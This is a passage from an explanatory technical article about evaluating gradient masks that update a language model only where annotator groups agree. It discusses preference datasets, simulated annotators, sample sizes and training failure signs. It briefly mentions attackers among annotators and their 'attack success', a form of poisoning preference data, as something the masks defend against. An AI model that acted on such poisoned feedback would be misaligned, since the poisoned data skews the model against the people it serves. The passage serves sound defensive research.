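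The fourth control leaves the suspect group out, as in Malkani's hospital audit. Suppose this lowers attack success to 2% with 70% average agreement, and a mask also lowers it to 2% but with 66% agreement. The four-point difference is the agreement lost by not knowing who the attackers are. Similarly, a run without the sincere minority would show whether the mask has in effect excluded that group.

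Finally, the researchers could randomly assign annotators to ten groups and apply the same mask. If the mask works as well with these groups as with the real ones, its benefit comes from filtering noise and not from finding what the real groups share.

### Data that identify people or groups

PRISM is a natural dataset to start with. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. The data include samples roughly matched to the UK and US censuses. But everyone wrote in English, and the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

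Testing a mask on PRISM is difficult because people wrote their own prompts, and their topics varied with age, gender and region. Two groups' gradients might therefore differ because one group asked about elections and the other about relationships, even if both groups would have judged the same responses alike.

The Community Alignment dataset avoids this for some prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses.

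"Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture: The Community Alignment Dataset" found that ordinary preference data can hide disagreement because the responses are too similar. It sorted responses by the values they expressed, such as traditional or secular. When a model wrote four responses to an everyday prompt, usually none of them expressed traditional values. Training on PRISM's responses to favor a particular set of values barely changed a model's behavior. When the training responses instead came from asking one model for four responses with diverse values, the trained model's win rate over the original rose from near chance to about 70–90%. A mask might therefore appear harmless on PRISM because people couldn't express their disagreement by choosing among its responses. Community Alignment uses the more diverse responses.

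GlobalOpinionQA covers more countries than Community Alignment but contains no comparisons of responses. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built it from 2,203 questions in Pew's international surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. It records what share of each country's respondents chose each answer. For example, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians considered a strong economy more important than a good democracy. Researchers could use it after training to check whether a mask moved a model's answers away from those of some countries' respondents. National averages can't show how the mask affected minorities within a country, and a model may answer surveys differently from ordinary requests.

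Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) used US census data and GPT-4 to create the 1,586 fictional Americans in *PERSONA*, with 200 comparisons for each. GPT-4 first answered a prompt without seeing the persona, then rewrote the answer to suit that persona, and the dataset treats the rewritten answer as preferred. Every persona therefore rejects the generic answer, which could make gradients agree even when the personas' values conflict.

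### What simulated annotators can show

Simulations are useful because researchers know the right answer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by assigning them weights on six moral concerns, such as equality and purity. In the 16th-century group, 75% were "traditionalists", with average weights of −1.0 on equality and 1.2 on purity. In the 21st-century group, 70% were "progressives", with average weights of 1.2 on equality and −0.6 on purity.

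Freedman then estimated each annotator's weights from their simulated choices. The estimates ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the true weights 86–91% of the time. This shows that the method can recover preferences of the assumed form, but not what people in the 16th century wanted, because Freedman chose the weights by hand. Freedman also estimated the weights using the same six concerns and formula that had generated the choices, which nobody would know for real people.

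A result that depends on assumptions about the groups can still be informative. Juries from a single century chose the same response under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so in only one of three. If groups differ roughly as the centuries did here, the choice of rule matters more when they vote together. A test of masks could vary the minority's size, the strength of its concern and the number of attackers, then compare each result with what the minority was known to want.

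Using language models to simulate annotators adds further errors. Durmus and colleagues asked a model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model assigned a 74% probability to "morally unacceptable", the answer about 31% of Russians gave. The survey *Beyond Consensus* warns that models' judgments understate human disagreement and may amplify stereotypes. A mask would look harmless if the simulated groups disagreed too little, and could look worse than it is if they were stereotyped.

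The errors may also be largest for the people the test is meant to protect. On three of the datasets in *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), models' labels were consistently least like those of young men from sub-Saharan Africa and most like those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Telling a model which group to imitate doesn't reliably fix this. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites one study in which simulated answers tracked those of the matching groups and another in which large gaps remained.

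Castricato and colleagues checked their simulations against people. They asked 80 participants to imitate 20 personas, and GPT-4's choices mostly agreed well with theirs, scoring 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the participants were acting out descriptions, so the check doesn't show that real members of a group would make the same choices. Simulations are good enough for finding bugs and testing attacks, but measuring harm to a minority requires feedback from its members.

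### How many comparisons a group needs

Suppose averaging agrees with a group's choices 70% of the time, and researchers want to know whether a mask lowers this to 65%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If they test the two models on separate sets of comparisons, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.70 − 0.65)²
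= 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025
≈ 1,370.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term is the combined variance of the two scores, and the last term is the squared difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates this type of calculation.

Few minorities have this much data. The typical person in PRISM supplied 19 comparisons, so a group would need about 72 people for each set, not counting training data. With two sets per group, a fifth of all PRISM comparisons would cover only about two groups, while a fifth of Community Alignment would cover 17.

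With 200 comparisons per model, researchers would detect the five-point fall only 19% of the time. If they observed a fall of exactly five points, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 14-point fall to a 4-point rise. Finding no significant difference would therefore be very weak evidence that the mask was harmless.

Testing both models on the same comparisons greatly reduces the number needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference between two models' scores on each question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 690 comparisons are enough. If the correlation is 0.8, which is plausible for two models that started from the same reference model, about 280 are enough.

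The required number also rises because several comparisons from one person aren't independent. Miller found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error. If each person supplies 19 comparisons and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 18 × 0.1 = 2.8, from 1,370 to about 3,840 comparisons from roughly 200 people. Adding people would help more than collecting extra comparisons from the same people.

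Testing ten groups separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, also gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the groups keeps that chance to at most 5% but raises the required number of test comparisons from 1,370 to about 2,330. More test comparisons won't show how much the result depends on a model's random starting point, so each run needs repeating with different starting points.

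### Signs of failure during training

Researchers can catch many problems before the final test by recording the share of parameters that pass the mask, each group's loss and each group's discarded gradient.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| About as many parameters pass as with random signs (11% at 8 out of 10) | Too few labels per group in each batch |
| Fewer parameters pass than with random signs | Groups split into opposing blocs |
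| Nearly all parameters pass | Groups or responses too similar |
| One group loses far more of its gradient than the others | A concern that only this group has, misread instructions or an attack |
| A group's loss rises even though the mask requires unanimity | Steps too large, noisy batches or leftover momentum |
| Blocked parameters keep moving | Momentum or weight decay applied after the mask |
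| Large jumps when a parameter finally passes | Adam dividing by a typical gradient size that shrank during the blockage |
| One group gets nearly all the weight under a worst-group rule | Random, internally divided or exaggerated feedback |

When few parameters pass the agreement test, recomputing the gradient signs with four times as many labels helps separate noise from real conflict between the groups, because extra labels reduce only the noise.
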